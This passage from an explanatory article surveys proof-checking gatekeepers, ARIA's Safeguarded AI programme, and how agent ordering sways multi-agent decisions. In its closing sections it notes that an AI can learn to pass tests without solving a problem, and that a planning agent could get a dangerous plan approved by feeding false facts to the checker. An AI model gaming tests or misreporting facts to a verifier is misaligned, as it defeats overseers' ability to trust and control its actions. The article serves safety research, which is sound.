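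The robots cleared 1.5 blockages per step on a map of San Francisco, compared with 2.3 in Kobe, and survival rates after 40 steps were 12 per cent lower in San Francisco. The same nine properties apply to both cities because none of them includes a deadline.

### When no authority is in charge of the interaction

The rescue team has one coordinator, but a real city has separate authorities that may not know how their systems affect each other. *Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical afternoon in Dubai. It is 48°C, a metro closure has sent about 15,000 commuters onto one road, and a cable develops a fault.

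The electricity agent saves power by cutting the supply to traffic signals, which it classes as deferrable. The traffic agent has no information about why the signals are failing and gives the main road longer green phases, which moves the congestion into residential streets. The police camera agent then detects more violations there and queues fines. No agent malfunctions, and the staff in each control room see only their own part of the problem.

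In assume-guarantee terms, the traffic agent assumes that its signals have power, but the electricity agent does not guarantee it. Butt and colleagues propose 25 measures in three layers: individual agents, the connections between them, and the city as a whole. One measure would require authorities to declare such dependencies in advance, so that the electricity agent could not cut power to the signals without clearance. Others would alert all three control rooms to the same event and let a resident contest a fine that several systems contributed to. The EU's AI Act leaves a gap here, because its right to an explanation excludes safety components of critical infrastructure.

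Butt and colleagues offer no proof or measurements, and they acknowledge that the framework "does not prevent" the cascade. They estimate that it would identify the cascade in about 30 minutes, but they haven't tested this. Declared dependencies would still be a useful starting point for a proof, because an engineer can't verify a contract that nobody has written down. Someone would also have to decide what the contract should say, since keeping every signal on could strain the grid further and threaten the cooling that hundreds of thousands of residents depend on.

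### ARIA's gatekeeper

The most ambitious of these projects is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan had three main parts. A world model describes mathematically how the relevant part of the world behaves. A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of harm. A gatekeeper lets an AI system take an action only with a proof that the action meets the specification in the world model.

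The plan uses the fact that checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. Suppose an agent plans how 30 buses will cross a town's single-lane bridge, some in each direction. In the world model, a crossing takes at most two minutes. The specification requires that buses going in opposite directions never be on the bridge together and that all 30 cross within 90 minutes.

There are more than 10³² possible orders, and a good timetable must also suit the passengers, so finding one may take a powerful AI system. A simple program can check a timetable with 29 comparisons, one for each pair of consecutive departures, to confirm that buses going in opposite directions leave at least two minutes apart. It also checks that the last bus leaves by minute 88. The program rejects any timetable that fails, whether the agent made a mistake or was trying to make the buses collide.

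Realistic systems need more elaborate certificates. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid. Proving directly that the grid stays stable may be infeasible, but an AI system could search for a mathematical function whose existence implies stability, and a small trusted program could check that function.

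### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop AI systems for this workflow, but dropped the plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says that general AI models had improved faster than expected and that he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools that such models could use. It also widened the tools' purpose beyond the control of physical systems to software and hardware verification, "auditable multi-agent systems" and less formal knowledge.

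According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main focus. First-round projects would run to completion. The original applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than general chat access. ARIA had thought developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but concluded from events that this was wrong.

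Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. Evidence that this can work comes from an earlier US programme, in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carries people. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. It could keep intruders out of the messages that many agents rely on, but it would not prevent physical failures, such as a flood disabling a radio mast.

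Software is also a more promising place to start because engineers define exactly what each instruction does, whereas nobody can define a flooded city that precisely. Ammann lists energy, transport and other physical systems as later targets. In one possible design, a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller are combined, much as in the Simplex architecture, and certified together.

### Electric cars and heat pumps as agents

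PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* project concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect to its grid. By charging or heating at better times, these devices could together provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. A central computer can't practically direct them all, so the researchers want to train learning agents to coordinate them. PSAL Oxford says grid operators and energy companies aren't adopting this method because it lacks safety guarantees.

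Cars that each stay within their own charging limits can still overload the local power network together. If 100,000 cars each start charging at 7 kilowatts when the price drops, demand jumps by 700 megawatts. A gatekeeper that checked each car alone would approve them all. To prevent an overload, it would have to check the combined plan or give each car a share of a total that the network can carry.

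The project's planned outputs are test problems, a software platform for training and testing agents, and an extension of that platform to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow. The results listed so far are a learning method that takes account of network limits and a way for AI data centres to help stabilise the grid's frequency by changing their power use, but neither is a gatekeeper.

### Does the pattern of interaction matter more than the agents?

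A gatekeeper checks the output of a system of agents. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should pay more attention to what happens inside the system, especially which agents see each other's opinions and in what order. They think this pattern affects the system's safety more than the size or alignment of each model does.

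The tests used 5,760 artificial credit applications. Four agents (a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate) considered each application in turn. Each agent saw the earlier opinions, and the last one made the decision. Within each test, only the order of the agents changed, while the applications, model and instructions stayed the same.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
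|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

In another arrangement, the four agents gave their opinions independently and a fifth made the decision, so the order no longer mattered. With the small model, the system approved 98.3 per cent of applications, including about 95 per cent of those with low credit scores. It treated different groups almost equally because it rejected very few applicants. The larger Llama model still distinguished between applicants, approving about 75 per cent of those with low scores and 90 per cent of those with high ones.

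These results are good evidence that order can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence for the larger claim. Bajaj and colleagues never compared well-aligned models with badly aligned ones, so they can't tell how much alignment matters. Model size clearly mattered, since the gap between the best and worst orders shrank from 59 percentage points in the small model to about 21 in the larger ones. One result supports their warning about larger models. Agents using the small model agreed with each other about 90 per cent of the time and corrected about 20 per cent of errors, while agents using the larger models agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected almost none. As with the committees of AI models that share errors, this agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right.

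Suppose four agents assess 100 requests for an ambulance in the same way. If the order of the agents mattered as much as it did for the small model, the city would send 36 ambulances with one order and 95 with another. A gatekeeper that examines one dispatch at a time might approve all of them, because each is permissible alone. To detect the problem, the specification would have to limit the total or compare the system's decisions when the agents' order changes. Designers can also remove the dependence on order, as in the case of the shelter quotas.

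### What a checked proof leaves to trust

If the gatekeeper works and agents can act only through it, nobody has to trust an agent's reasons for proposing an action. This is a considerable advantage over supervising agents by reading their explanations, which may be persuasive but wrong. Dalrymple also points out that an AI system can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but a proof must cover every case.

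A bus timetable can be proved safe in the world model and still be dangerous if the model is wrong. If floodwater slows a crossing from two minutes to four, a bus may enter the bridge while another is still coming towards it. The same problem arises if the model leaves out a fire engine that also uses the bridge. If the agent that plans the timetable also supplies the crossing time or the list of vehicles, it can get a dangerous plan approved by reporting the wrong facts. The town then still has to trust the agent, unless it gets those facts from a source the agent can't influence.

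An agent can also do anything the specification allows. It could follow both rules for the bridge and still send the hospital's bus last. Ammann writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs become easier to produce. People can focus their checking there, but they may need AI systems to help write and review the specifications. Ammann acknowledges that the programme's success still depends on how aligned and reliable those systems are.

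The city should decide whether the hospital's bus goes first, rather than leaving that to a proof checker. The programme funds research on how affected people could take part in such decisions, including when their preferences conflict or are only partly known.

Separate gatekeepers can also approve actions that are dangerous together. Suppose the fire service and the bus company each have one, and each has a valid proof that its own vehicles can cross the bridge safely between 12:00 and 12:02. Unless each proof covers the other's vehicles, or the two organisations have agreed on separate times, the vehicles can meet on the bridge. Each organisation also needs a way to confirm that the other's proof applies to the system in use, not an earlier version.

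Ammann proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model and warn when they don't match. If the first bus takes four minutes to cross, a monitor can stop the next one before it enters. The gatekeeper can't approve a new timetable until someone corrects the model and the agent finds another proof, so the town needs a default action until then. Holding every bus prevents a collision on the bridge but strands passengers on the side that is flooding.
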